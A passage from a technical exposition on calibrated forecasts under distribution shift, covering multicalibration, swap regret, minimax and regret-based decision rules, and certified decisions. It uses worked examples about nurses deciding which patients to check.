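An accurate average helps the manager who plans beds, but the nurses need the score to be right at each value. Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, give conditions under which multicalibration carries over to the target population. The developer has to check the score in the source population on the product of every reweighting function with every group function. The score is then multicalibrated in the target for the original groups, with an extra error proportional to the distance between the density ratio and the nearest reweighting function.

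*HappyMap* (Deng, Dwork and Zhang, 2023) extends the reweighting argument to squared error and to prediction intervals, ranges meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability such as 90%. The intervals' coverage in the target differs from the stated probability by at most α plus the distance from the density ratio to the class. For squared error, the developer also needs a class of functions that contains a good approximation to the true probabilities.

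*Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) proves a still stronger result. With a rich enough class of functions, a multicalibrated predictor has nearly the lowest squared error that any predictor could achieve in every target that differs from the source only by covariate shift. But for a score with ten distinct values to come within 0.03 of the best squared error, the theorem requires a mean squared calibration error of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, which no realistic dataset could confirm.

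### Where reweighting fails

The density ratio may be far from every function that the developer checked. Kim and colleagues showed this with surveys of whether people voted in the 2014 US midterm election. They used 31,319 online interviews as the source and created artificial targets by exaggerating the differences between those interviews and a set of higher-quality surveys. When the shift followed a logistic formula, the predictor corrected with ridge regression kept its error low, but the one corrected with decision trees made considerable errors. The tree-corrected predictor did well when the shift followed a decision tree.

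The guarantee is also weaker for groups that are rare in the source. For a target described by a function h in the class, Ye and Li's bound on the error is α divided by the average of h in the source. If a group makes up 1% of the source and all of the target, a tolerance of α = 0.001 in the source allows an error of 0.1 in the target.

When a group is missing from the source, the density ratio is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (2022) proves that if a representation learned from the source is useful in some target, there are infinitely many other targets where it does worse than predicting the same value for everyone. A representation is a summary of the features that a model learns to use. The result holds because covariate shift places no restriction on outcomes outside the source.

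Reweighting by features also cannot correct for concept shift. If the second hospital's treatment halves the risk for old patients, no weighting of the first hospital's patients by their features can account for that change.

### When the same features mean different risks

Wu and colleagues address concept shift by letting the weights depend on the outcome as well as the features. Their condition is that, for every weight function h(x, y) in a class and every predicted value v,

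E_source[ h(x, y)·(y − v) | p(x) = v ] = 0.

The joint density ratio compares how common each combination of features and outcome is in the two populations. If h is this ratio, this condition means that the score is calibrated in the target. If the class contains the joint density ratio of every target considered, the score is calibrated in all of them. If the condition holds only approximately, with a mean squared error of α, no relabelling of the scores can reduce the squared error in any of these targets by more than 2√α.

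However, the method can recover only calibration, and accuracy may suffer. Suppose that half of the patients in each of two hospitals have a high laboratory reading. In the first hospital, 30% of the patients with high readings fall ill and 10% of the others do. The second hospital uses a different test kit, and the two rates are reversed. A score that predicts the first hospital's rates from the reading has an average squared error of 0.15 in the first hospital but 0.19 in the second. A score that ignores the reading and gives everyone 0.2 is calibrated in both hospitals, with an average squared error of 0.16 in each. No single score can match the best one in both hospitals, because the best predictions differ.

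Wu and colleagues prove that their condition is equivalent to invariance, meaning that the same way of turning the chosen features into predictions is best in every population. Using more features usually improves accuracy but leaves fewer populations in which the score is invariant. At the extreme, the class of weights may be too rich for any useful predictor to satisfy the condition. For example, if h(x, y) = y and the outcome is yes-or-no, the reweighted population contains only patients who fall ill, so a score calibrated both there and in the source would have to predict every outcome perfectly.

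The developer also has to know which shifts to include. Wu and colleagues use training data from several labelled environments, such as different occupations in a dataset on income, and hope that new environments will differ in similar ways. On that dataset, their method reduced the typical error from 0.487 with ordinary training to 0.428, while a model trained on data from the target reached 0.332. The method barely helped with predicting poverty from satellite images of new countries. Performance there was measured by the correlation between predictions and outcomes in urban or rural areas, whichever was lower. This correlation was 0.48 with ordinary training, 0.50 with their method, and 0.71 for a model trained on data from the target.

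### Why assumptions about the target are unavoidable

Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, study a learner that sees cases with outcomes from the source but only features from the target. They consider three assumptions:

- Covariate shift holds.
- The features have similar distributions in the two populations, as measured by the sets that the learner's rules can distinguish.
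- At least one rule in the learner's class has a low error in both populations.

*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) sets out the resulting theorems, which show that covariate shift and only one of the other two assumptions are not enough. With probability at least one half, the learner's error in the target can be at least one half, which is no better than tossing a coin.

A small example shows why the distributions need to be similar. Suppose everyone in the source is under 60 and stays well, while everyone in the target is over 60. The learner's class contains two rules, "nobody falls ill" and "everyone over 60 falls ill", and both are perfect in the source. The first is also perfect in the target if everyone there stays well, and the second is if everyone there falls ill. Covariate shift holds in either case, because no age appears in both populations. But the learner sees the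 same data in both cases, and a rule that is wrong about a fraction e of the target in one case is wrong about 1 − e in the other, so its error is at least one half in at least one case.

Similar distributions are not enough either. Suppose the only feature is a reading with many decimal places, and the final digit is always even in the source and always odd in the target. Rules that act above a cut-off cannot distinguish these populations. But no exact reading occurs in both, so everyone in the source could stay well and everyone in the target could fall ill without violating covariate shift. The third assumption fails here because no cut-off works in both populations.

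These theorems show that assuming covariate shift alone guarantees very little. They are consistent with universal adaptability, which gives a useful bound only when the density ratio is finite and close to the class. Ben David and colleagues also found pairs of problems that look identical in the training data, yet reweighting the source greatly improves learning in one and badly harms it in the other.

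Target cases without known outcomes can help under stronger assumptions. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) proves that even when a simple rule fits the target perfectly, the total number of cases needed can grow without limit as the number of possible feature values grows. But in some settings, most of these can be target cases without outcomes, and no more source cases with outcomes are needed than in ordinary learning. It may therefore be worth collecting a hospital's existing patient records before the patients' outcomes are known.

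### Choosing which populations to guard against

A developer who cannot identify the target can still prepare for a range of possible ones. Distributionally robust optimisation trains a model for the worst population in a set. The set usually contains every population Q within a chosen distance ρ, called the radius, of the source P. The developer looks for the model or decision θ that minimises

max over Q with distance(Q, P) ≤ ρ of E_Q[ ℓ(θ, y) ].

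The distance determines which populations the set can contain. The χ² divergence measures how unevenly we must reweight the source cases to get Q, so the set contains only new mixtures of cases that already occur in the source. The Wasserstein distance measures how far we must move the cases to get Q, so the set can also contain populations with patients somewhat older than anyone in the source.

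The radius can determine which model the method selects. Suppose model A has an average loss of 0.10 for young patients and 0.50 for old ones, while model B has 0.15 and 0.35. If 20% of the source patients are old, A's average loss is 0.18 and B's is 0.19, so ordinary training selects A. B has the lower average loss when more than 25% of patients are old. If the set contains every population whose share of old patients is within ρ of 20%, the method selects A when ρ is less than 5 percentage points and B when it is more.

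More data from the source can't settle the choice of ρ. With 1,000 source patients, the developer knows the share of old patients there to within about 2.5 points, so a radius of 2.5 points allows for sampling error, and the method chooses A. A million patients would justify a smaller radius. But neither sample shows whether the next hospital has 25% or 70% old patients. The user has to justify the radius from other evidence, such as their own admission records, past differences between hospitals, or a planned change in treatment. The bound is valid for any radius, but it applies to the user's hospital only if that hospital lies inside the set.

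*Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift* (Cheng, Zhu and Xie, 2026) illustrates the same gap with a retailer deciding how much stock to order. When unmet demand costs three times as much as a surplus, the best order is the 75th percentile of demand in the deployment distribution. If demand rises, the 75th percentile of past demand is too low, however precisely the retailer has measured it.

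Robust training had mixed results in Wu and colleagues' experiments. A method based on the χ² divergence predicted a ship's power consumption in new conditions with a typical error of 1.69, compared with 1.92 for ordinary training and 1.18 for a model trained on data from those conditions. A related method, which trains for the worst of several labelled groups, did worse than ordinary training on the poverty data, with a correlation of 0.38 compared with 0.48. On the income data, its error was 0.481 when the researchers chose its settings by average performance in training and 0.449 when they used performance in the worst training group. The ship and poverty results varied a lot between runs.

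### Regret when an adversary chooses the outcomes

A forecaster who issues predictions every day may have no stable source or target population to compare. *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (Lu, Roth and Shi, 2025) studies forecasters who face an adversary and draw each prediction at random from a distribution. The randomness matters because an adversary who could foresee the exact prediction could make the event happen whenever the prediction was below 0.5 and prevent it otherwise, so every prediction would be wrong by at least 0.5.

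External regret compares the user's results with those of the best fixed action. Swap regret is more demanding. For each action, it takes the rounds in which the user chose that action and compares the results with those of the best single action for those rounds. The table gives average travel times in minutes for a commuter who takes the motorway on 50 days and drives through the city centre on another 50.

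| Route | The 50 motorway days | The 50 city-centre days | All days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route actually taken | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| Always the motorway | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Always the city centre | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Always the coast road | 30 | 50 | 40 |

No fixed route beats the commuter's average of 30 minutes, so the commuter has no external regret. But taking the coast road on the days the commuter took the motorway would have saved 10 minutes each time, so the swap regret averages 5 minutes a day.

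A calibrated forecast would give every user low swap regret, but Lu and colleagues note that no forecaster can guarantee a total calibration error on the order of √T over T rounds against an adversary. U-calibration, which Kleinberg and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids this obstacle by requiring only low external regret for every user who has a bounded loss and uses the plug-in response. Forecasters can keep this regret on the order of √T because no single user's decisions depend on the forecast being right at every value.

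*High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2025) guarantees low swap regret for many users at once. Its forecaster keeps a list of events, such as "this user's plug-in response is the motorway" or "it is raining and this user's plug-in response is the coast road", and makes the forecasts nearly unbiased over the rounds in which each event occurs. This is decision calibration for all the listed users, optionally with added conditions such as the weather.

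In each round, the algorithm gives more weight to the events with the largest accumulated bias. It then looks for a random forecast that keeps the weighted bias close to zero whatever the outcome. Such a forecast exists because the forecaster could copy the outcome if the adversary had to reveal it first. The algorithm simulates this reversed game many times and draws its forecast from the results. Noarov and colleagues report that Roth and Shi later used the method to give all downstream users low swap regret without knowing their losses in advance.

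### What low regret leaves open

For an event that occurs n times, the total bias grows roughly as √n, so the average bias shrinks as 1/√n. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average bias is 0.02 for an event that occurs 2,500 times and 0.2 for one that occurs 25 times. A user who rarely takes some action therefore gets only a weak guarantee for that action.

Low regret, like the omniprediction inequality, only bounds the loss relative to a set of alternatives. Suppose that 5% of patients fall ill in the first half of a year and 50% in the second half. Under the nurses' loss function, checking everyone all year gives an average loss of 0.725 and checking no one gives 1.1. A forecast that leads the nurses to an average loss of 0.725 therefore has zero external regret, even though skipping the checks in the first half and making them in the second would give an average loss of only 0.35.

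The comparison also treats the outcomes as given, so it can't show what would have happened if different actions had changed them. And some outcomes never become known, such as whether the applicants a lender rejected would have repaid.

*Dynamic Regret Bounds for Online Omniprediction with Long Term Constraints* (Bechavod, Lu and Roth, 2025) addresses changing conditions by comparing each user with sequences of actions that may switch from time to time. Regret against these sequences, called dynamic regret, stays small relative to the number of rounds T as long as the number of switches does too. Users can also have long-run constraints. Each user treats the prediction as exactly right and chooses the best action that would then satisfy the constraints. Total violations grow more slowly than T, and users don't have to keep track of past violations.

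Suppose the nurses' hospital requires missed cases to stay below 2% of patients over the year. Researchers have known since 2009 that no method can always keep up with the best fixed action that meets such a constraint only on average. The usual comparison therefore includes only fixed actions that would have met the constraint in every round. Once one patient has fallen ill, checking everyone is the only fixed action that qualifies. A comparison using dynamic regret also includes strategies that skip checks during a long run of patients who all stay well. Bechavod and colleagues' theorem assumes that both the losses and the constraints are linear in the outcome.

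Every loss is linear in a yes-or-no outcome, but a retailer's loss is usually not linear in demand. Lu and colleagues handle non-linear losses by approximating them as combinations of simpler functions of the outcome and predicting the average of each function. This gives users low swap regret even when the alternatives include rules that depend on the features. The guarantee covers any loss that changes by a limited amount for each unit of change in the outcome, including those of risk-averse users. When the outcome has several parts, such as demand for several products, the general bounds grow exponentially with the number of parts, but for some families of losses that economists use, they grow only polynomially.

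A guarantee that covers every user can be impossible. Liu and colleagues consider a forecaster who competes with two rules, which predict x and x + 1/4, where x is the only feature. They prove that for any forecaster, some sequence and some proper loss between 0 and 1 give a regret of at least T/12. The proof uses coin tosses as outcomes. After each toss, the adversary picks the next value of x from a narrower interval, so that a single threshold separates all the heads from all the tails. The forecaster can't predict the tosses, but a user who acts at the right threshold would have lost nothing by following one of the two rules.

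The forecaster can do much better if the users' losses are on a finite list or are mixable. A loss is mixable if a single forecast can replace several conflicting ones with little additional loss, whatever the outcome. Squared error is mixable, but the nurses' loss is not, because their action changes abruptly at 0.2. The table compares the guarantees that Liu and colleagues prove or cite for a fixed set of comparison rules. The last column omits constants and logarithms, except in the final row.

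| Losses covered | Compared with | Regret after T rounds | Average per round when T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite list of mixable proper losses | Rules that use features | Constant | 0.000001 |
| All mixable proper losses | Rules that use features | T^(1/3) | 0.0001 |
| Finite list of bounded losses | Rules that use features | √T | 0.001 |
| All bounded proper losses | Fixed forecasts | √T | 0.001 |
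| All bounded proper losses | Two rules that use one feature | At least T/12 | 0.083 |

Adding users to a finite list increases the regret only slightly, because the regret grows with the square root of the logarithm of the list's length. With two comparison rules and a million different losses on the list, the average regret after a million rounds is about 0.004, again ignoring constants. The guarantee can cover the nurses and doctors if the forecaster lists their losses before the first prediction.

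## How to act on a forecast with a partial guarantee

When a score is fully calibrated, no rule based only on the score does better than the plug-in response, which treats the score as correct. Most forecasters can't guarantee full calibration. They may guarantee only that the average prediction matches the average outcome, either overall or within a few groups. The user then has to decide how far to trust each score.

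### The possibilities that a guarantee leaves open

Kiyani, Hassani, Pappas and Roth, in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, treat a guarantee as information that rules out some possible truths. Let q(v) be the fraction of patients with score v who fall ill. The user sees the scores but does not know q. Each condition in the guarantee has the form

E[ h(p(x)) · (q(p(x)) − p(x)) ] = 0,

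where h is a weight function that depends only on the score. If h is 1 for every score, the condition means that the average score equals the overall illness rate. If the condition holds for every possible h, the score is fully calibrated, and the only truth left is q(v) = v.

The minimax rule minimizes the worst-case loss over the truths that the guarantee leaves possible. It acts as if the score were correct when the score is fully calibrated, and ignores the score when there is no guarantee. For guarantees in between, Kiyani and colleagues find the possible truth under which even a user who knew it would have the highest loss, then choose the best action for each score under that truth.

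This method needs care when two actions tie. With no guarantee, the worst illness rate for the nurses is 0.2, where checking and skipping both have an average loss of 0.8. But checking everyone can lose up to 1 per patient, while skipping everyone can lose up to 4. Preciado (2026) points out in *Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control* that a best response to the worst truth is therefore not always the minimax rule, which may have to be random. Nurses who check each patient with probability 80% lose 0.8 on average whatever the illness rate.

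### Why decision calibration is enough

Decision calibration requires the predictions to be right on average over the cases that lead a particular user to each action. For the nurses, the average score must match the illness rate both among the patients they check and among those they skip.

Suppose the nurses check 100 patients scored 0.3 and 100 scored 0.5. The scores imply that 80 of these 200 patients will fall ill. Decision calibration guarantees this total but not the split between the two groups, which could be 30 and 50, 50 and 30, or 0 and 80. The nurses' loss is the same in each case, because checking all 200 patients gives 120 false alarms.

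Kiyani and colleagues prove that the plug-in response is then minimax optimal. Its average loss is the same under every possibility that the guarantee allows. If every score is exactly right, which is one of those possibilities, no other rule based on the scores does better, so every other rule has a worst case that is at least as bad. Skipping the patients scored 0.3 would lower the nurses' loss by 100 if none of those patients fell ill, but raise it by 50 if 30 of them did. Adding further guarantees doesn't change the conclusion, because they never rule out the case in which the scores are right. The result compares the plug-in response with every rule based on the scores, whereas swap regret compares it only with rules that replace one action with another throughout.

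Preciado shows that this argument holds whenever the user's actual average loss equals the loss they would calculate from the scores. Under this condition, errors among the patients the nurses check can offset errors among those they skip.

One score can be decision calibrated for many users at once. To serve both the nurses and the doctors, it must be right on average for scores up to 0.2, from 0.2 to 0.8, and above 0.8. A hundred users with two actions each add at most 200 conditions. If the score has small errors, the plug-in response is still within 5ε of the minimax rule, provided that the total error in each of the nurses' two groups, divided by the number of all patients, is at most ε.

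The reduction is much larger when there are many possible outcomes. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced decision calibration for problems such as diagnosing skin lesions. A model that gives each of seven diseases a probability in steps of 0.1 can produce 8,008 different forecasts, and full calibration has to hold for each one. A clinic choosing between three treatments needs only three groups of forecasts, one for each treatment. Zhao and colleagues prove that decision calibration can be checked or achieved for every user with a limited number of actions, using a number of cases that grows only polynomially with the number of actions and outcomes. Their correction doesn't increase the model's squared error, and it lets users work out their average loss in advance, which helps a hospital that can't follow up all of its patients.

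Like full calibration, decision calibration doesn't make a forecast informative, and a forecast that lacks it isn't always harmful. In an example from Hu and Wu's *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024), it rains on 20% of the days with a 40% forecast and on 80% of those with a 60% forecast. Someone who takes an umbrella when the forecast is above 50% loses nothing from the miscalibration, but expects to be wrong on 40% of days when they are wrong on only 20%.

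### When the guarantee covers only the average

Suppose 90% of patients score 0.1 and 10% score 0.6, and the nurses know only that the average score, 0.15, equals the overall illness rate. If they follow the plug-in response, they check the patients who scored 0.6. The minimax rule instead has them treat every patient as having a risk of 0.15, which is below their threshold of 0.2, so they check nobody.

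If nobody is checked, the loss is 4 × 0.15 = 0.60 per patient in every possible case. The loss from the plug-in response depends on how the illness is divided between the two groups.

| Possible truth | Ill among those scored 0.1 | Ill among those scored 0.6 | Cost of checking nobody | Cost of plug-in response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scores are right | 10% | 60% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| The scores carry no information | 15% | 15% | 0.60 | 0.625 |
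| Worst case for the plug-in response | 16.7% | 0% | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Best case for the plug-in response | 5.6% | 100% | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The minimax rule therefore gives up a saving of 0.20 if the scores are right, but avoids an extra cost of 0.025 if they carry no information and 0.10 in the worst case.

A guarantee for several bands of scores makes the rule less drastic. Kiyani and colleagues show that the user should respond to the average score in each band. If the band from 0.1 to 0.3 has an average of 0.22, the nurses should check everyone in it, including patients scored 0.12. Common recalibration methods provide this kind of guarantee, for example by adjusting the scores in each band to match past outcomes. If a band ends at 0.2, the guarantee includes decision calibration for the nurses, and the plug-in response is minimax optimal again.

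### What the minimax rule cost in two experiments

Ordinary training can provide a partial guarantee. If a neural network's last layer is linear and training has fully minimised squared error, the average of p(x)·(y − p(x)) is zero. Kiyani and colleagues derived a minimax rule from this condition alone and compared it with the plug-in response on two datasets.

In the first experiment, a network predicted the daily number of riders in a bike-sharing scheme, and the user set capacity at 0.8, 1.0 or 1.2 times the normal level. In the second, it predicted house values in California, and the user chose an investment level of 0.6, 0.75 or 0.9. The researchers measured the average payoff on ordinary test data and on two altered versions of the outcomes. Each altered version was the worst case for one of the two rules among the outcomes that satisfied the condition.

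| Dataset and rule | Ordinary test data | Worst case for the minimax rule | Worst case for the plug-in response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bikes, plug-in response | 0.474 | 0.402 | 0.393 |
| Bikes, minimax rule | 0.463 | 0.410 | 0.412 |
| Housing, plug-in response | 0.216 | 0.160 | 0.155 |
| Housing, minimax rule | 0.207 | 0.164 | 0.166 |

On the bike data, the minimax rule's payoff was 0.011 lower than the plug-in response's in ordinary conditions and 0.019 higher in the plug-in response's worst case. If a user expects one of these two situations, the minimax rule has the higher average payoff only if they give the worst case a probability of at least 37%. On the housing data, the threshold is 45%.

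The researchers constructed the worst cases from the theory, which had already predicted which rule would win. The results show how much protection the minimax rule offers, but not how often a user would need it. The housing test also effectively gives the user only two actions to choose between, because at the costs the researchers chose, an investment of 0.75 always pays more than one of 0.9.

### When the user knows how large the errors can be

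A user may instead have a limit on the size of the errors. In *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, Rothblum and Yona (2022) assume that the illness rate at every score is within α of the score, and look for the treatment threshold with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the extra loss compared with the best threshold in hindsight.

In one example, a doctor should treat patients whose risk is above 0.05, and a patient has a score of 0.04. If α is 0.08, the true risk could be as high as 0.12 or as low as 0, since risk can't be negative. If the doctor treats the patient, the risk could turn out to be up to 0.05 below the threshold, but if the doctor doesn't, it could be up to 0.07 above. The doctor should treat, because not treating could be the larger mistake.

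In general, if the usual threshold t is between α/2 and α, the new threshold is 2t − α, which is 0.02 in this example. If t is below α/2, the doctor should treat everyone. Thresholds close to 1 rise in the same way, and those between α and 1 − α stay the same, because the errors around them can be equally large in both directions. So the nurses would keep their threshold of 0.2 unless α was above 0.2. With α = 0.3, they would lower it to 0.1, and the doctors would raise theirs from 0.8 to 0.9.

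Medical thresholds can be so low that small prediction errors matter. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) cites an American guideline that recommends considering preventive drugs when the predicted five-year risk of invasive breast cancer is above 1.66%. If the predictions could be wrong by 2 percentage points, Rothblum and Yona's formula would lower this threshold to 1.32%. If they could be wrong by up to 3.4 points, everyone would be above the threshold.

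Rothblum and Yona tested their thresholds on 2,159 patients with brain injuries, 23% of whom died within six months. When they trained the model on few patients, the cautious thresholds gave better decisions than the usual ones. With more training data, assuming a large α made the decisions considerably worse. Setting α to the largest error at any score often made them worse too, because a few high-risk patients determined that error. They got better results with a version of the formula based on the average error.

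They also trained the model without data on whether patients had suffered hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The model was poorly calibrated for patients who had suffered it, and at some thresholds using the model for them was worse than ignoring it. Cautious thresholds with α = 0.2 removed nearly all of this harm. However, the user has to choose α, and calibration on the original patients would not have revealed the right value for this group.

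### How two similar models can lead to different losses

Small errors also matter when many scores lie close to a threshold. *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (Du, Ngo and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which half of the patients are certain to fall ill and the other half are certain to stay well. The user treats patients scored above 0.5 and loses 1 for every wrong decision. In one version, the models' scores differ by only 0.02.

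| | Score for patients who stay well | Score for patients who fall ill | Mean squared error | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.2605 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.2601 | 1 |

A user who follows model A treats nobody and is wrong half the time, while one who follows model B treats exactly the wrong patients. But model B has the lower squared error, so an earlier procedure for making models agree changes A's scores to match B's, which doubles the user's loss.

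Checking decision calibration would expose the difference. Model A's scores average 0.48 among the patients the user leaves untreated, but 50% of them fall ill. Model B gives a score of 0.51 to the patients the user treats, but none of them fall ill. Du and colleagues therefore add decision calibration, for a finite list of users, to the procedure that makes the models agree. They need both because two decision-calibrated models can still recommend different actions for many of the same patients.

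### Users who know more than the score

The calibration theorems compare the plug-in response only with other rules based on the score. Jessica Hullman argues in a 2024 blog post that this leaves out many real users. Hospitals keep doctors involved partly because they expect them to notice things that the model can't. Otherwise, they could automate the decision.

Suppose a calibrated score gives 500 patients 0.1 and another 500 patients 0.3. A nurse is worried about 200 of them because of signs the model does not use.

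| | Scored 0.1 | Scored 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse not worried | 10 of 400 fall ill (2.5%) | 140 of 400 fall ill (35%) |
| Nurse worried | 40 of 100 fall ill (40%) | 10 of 100 fall ill (10%) |
| All patients | 50 of 500 fall ill (10%) | 150 of 500 fall ill (30%) |

Under the plug-in response, the nurse checks every patient scored 0.3, for an average loss of 0.55. If the nurse also checks the worrying patients scored 0.1, the loss falls to 0.45. The best rule has a loss of 0.40, but strangely, it has the nurse check the worrying patients scored 0.1 and skip the worrying patients scored 0.3.

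*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) assumes that a rational user never becomes less willing to act when either the score or their own level of concern rises. It proves that in infinitely many situations no rule of this kind is best, even when the score is perfectly calibrated and the user's judgement is sound on average.

As a remedy, they propose making the score multicalibrated for groups defined by the user's own judgement. In the example, before showing the score, the forecaster would record whether the nurse was worried, and then recalibrate the score separately for the two groups. The scores would become the percentages in the first two rows of the table, and the usual threshold of 0.2 would give the best rule. Data from four tasks in which people received a classifier's advice suggest that decisions were better where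 the scores fitted people's own judgements in this way. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) adds that when the fit is perfect, users can also learn the best rule more efficiently.

A second forecast also provides extra information, but calibration doesn't determine how to combine the two. According to *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026), even when every forecast is calibrated, the best result a cautious user can guarantee may be worse than what they would get by combining the forecasts correctly.

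### Should a user plan for the worst case?

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed the minimax rule for people with no credible way to assign probabilities to the possible truths. Leonard Savage objected in 1951 that it was "ultrapessimistic" and could lead people to ignore any amount of evidence.

Suppose a standard treatment cures exactly 50% of patients, and a new one cures 95 out of 100 in a trial. If the new treatment's true cure rate is only 49%, any rule that adopts it after such a result will occasionally do so by luck, so the rule's average cure rate will be slightly below 50%. Always using the standard treatment guarantees 50%, so it is the minimax rule however well the trial goes.

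Savage suggested minimising the largest regret instead. Regret is the extra loss compared with the best action for whatever turns out to be true. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) reports that in trials like this one, this rule comes close to choosing whichever treatment did better.

The two criteria also disagree about what the nurses who know only the average illness rate should do. If everyone scored 0.6 falls ill, checking nobody gives a loss of 0.60 when the nurses could have kept it to 0.20, so the regret is 0.40. The plug-in response has a regret of at most 0.10, reached when none of those patients falls ill. Savage's criterion therefore favours the plug-in response over checking nobody, although checking a random 80% of the patients scored 0.6 would lower the largest regret slightly, to 0.08.

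Dominitz and Manski favour regret because a rule whose largest regret is small is close to the best possible in every situation. They also use it to ask when a developer can publish predictions and leave the thresholds to users. If the model can represent the true probabilities, the largest regret of the plug-in response shrinks to zero as the amount of data grows, whatever losses the user faces. If it can't, some regret usually remains even with unlimited data, and choosing the model and the thresholds together can reduce it.

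Minimizing the largest regret has its own weakness. Herman Chernoff pointed out in 1954 that adding an option nobody chooses can change the decision between two others. Suppose action A loses 2 or 6, depending on which of two things is true, and action B loses 7 or 0. Their largest regrets are 6 and 5, so the criterion selects B. If we add an action C that loses 0 or 12, B's largest regret rises to 7 while A's stays at 6, so the criterion selects A. Manski's *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) cites Amartya Sen's reply that violating an axiom against such reversals is not in itself a reason to reject a criterion. Manski adds that the violation never leads anyone to choose an action that is worse than another in every respect.

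A Bayesian would object to both criteria because they ignore how probable each possible truth is. The nurses' worst case requires illness to be more common among patients scored 0.1 than among those scored 0.6. A Bayesian user needs only the illness rate they expect among patients scored 0.6, and should check those patients if it is above 20%. Someone with any experience of risk scores would probably expect a rate above 20% in a group scored so high, since the average for all patients is 15%.

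One reply is that people can disagree about the probabilities, and *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* notes that there is no consensus on which to use when the user has no credible ones. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler offered a compromise, giving axioms for a person who considers several probability distributions and judges each action by its lowest expected payoff among them. Such a person can leave out far-fetched possibilities, but the rule of Kiyani and colleagues can't, because it includes every possibility the guarantee allows.

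More data can make the choice of criterion unnecessary. Suppose the hospital looks up 100 past patients scored 0.6 and finds that 40 of them fell ill. The Hoeffding margin is about 0.14, so with 95% confidence the illness rate is at least 26%, provided that future patients resemble past ones. Checking these patients is then better than skipping them at every illness rate the data leave open. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes a consensus among decision theorists that nobody should choose an action when another is at least as good in every possible situation and better in some. Wald, Savage and the Bayesian would therefore all check these patients, even though the data are far too few to show that the score of 0.6 is right.

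## Recommended actions with a proven bound on loss

The nurses who looked up 100 past patients with a score of 0.6 can use those records to bound the average loss from checking, as well as to decide whether to check. With 95% confidence, the illness rate θ in this group is between 26% and 54%. Checking has an average loss of 1 − θ, which is at most 0.74 over that range, while skipping has an average loss of 4θ, which could be as high as 2.1. An analyst can therefore recommend checking and report 0.74 as a bound on its average loss.

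Andrews and Chen (2025), in *Certified Decisions*, call such a bound a certificate. Let Y be the data, δ(Y) the action the analyst recommends and R(Y) the bound. R(Y) is a certificate if

P( L(δ(Y), θ) ≤ R(Y) ) ≥ 1 − α

for every θ and every distribution of the data that the analyst's assumptions allow. The probability refers to the data before anyone has seen them, so over many datasets at most a fraction α of the bounds fail.

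### From a confidence set to a certificate and back

A confidence set is a range of values, computed from the data, that contains the true θ with probability at least 1 − α. To turn it into a certificate, the analyst finds each action's worst loss over the set, recommends the action whose worst loss is smallest, and reports that loss. If the set contains the true θ, the recommended action's actual loss can't exceed the reported loss, so the bound holds with probability at least 1 − α.

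Users the analyst has never met can use the same set. Doctors deciding about the drug would find that giving it to these patients could have an average loss of 2.9, while withholding it would lose at most 0.54, so they should withhold it and take 0.54 as their certificate. All certificates computed this way hold whenever the interval contains the true illness rate, so there is a 95% chance that they all hold at once, however many users there are.

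Andrews and Chen also prove the converse. Suppose an analyst recommends an action with a valid certificate but doesn't explain the method. We can always match or improve on it with a worst-case choice over some confidence set:

1. Collect every value of θ at which the recommended action's loss is no larger than the certificate.
2. This collection contains the true θ exactly when the certificate holds, which has probability at least 1 − α. It is therefore a confidence set.
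3. Over this set, the recommended action's worst loss is at most the certificate, because step 1 left out every value where it would be larger.
4. The action with the smallest worst loss over the set does at least as well, so its certificate is at least as low. If no action reaches the minimum exactly, one that comes close enough will do.

Suppose the analyst tells the nurses to skip a group of patients, with a certificate of 1.2. Skipping loses no more than 1.2 when the illness rate is 30% or less. At those rates, checking loses at most 1, so the analyst should have recommended checking, with a certificate of 1.

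The analyst has to choose the confidence set, because the theorem doesn't specify one. Only the lower end of the interval matters to the nurses, so an analyst working for them alone could put the whole 5% risk of error there. This would raise the lower end from 26% to 28% and reduce the certificate from 0.74 to 0.72.

The user also has to decide whether to bound loss or regret, because the two can lead to different choices. Suppose the estimated benefit of a treatment is 1 unit with a standard error of 1, so the 95% interval runs from −0.96 to 2.96. A user who wants to bound loss should not treat, because the benefit could be negative. A user who wants the smallest bound on regret should treat, because within that interval treating could be at most 0.96 units worse than not treating, while not treating could be 2.96 units worse than treating. The same reasoning favors treatment whenever the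 estimate is positive.

### When to adopt a recommendation

A hospital manager who can't redo the analysis can still use the certificate. Suppose all losses lie between 0 and 1, and the manager has a safe default with a known loss C, such as keeping the present routine. The rule is to adopt the recommendation only if its certificate is at most C. There are three cases:

- If the certificate is above C, the manager keeps the default and loses C.
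- If the manager adopts and the certificate holds, the loss is at most the certificate, and therefore at most C.
- If the manager adopts and the certificate fails, the loss can be as high as 1, which is 1 − C more than the default. This has a probability of at most α.

The expected loss is therefore at most C + α(1 − C). With C = 0.3 and α = 0.05, this bound is 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.335. With 99% certificates, it would fall to 0.307.

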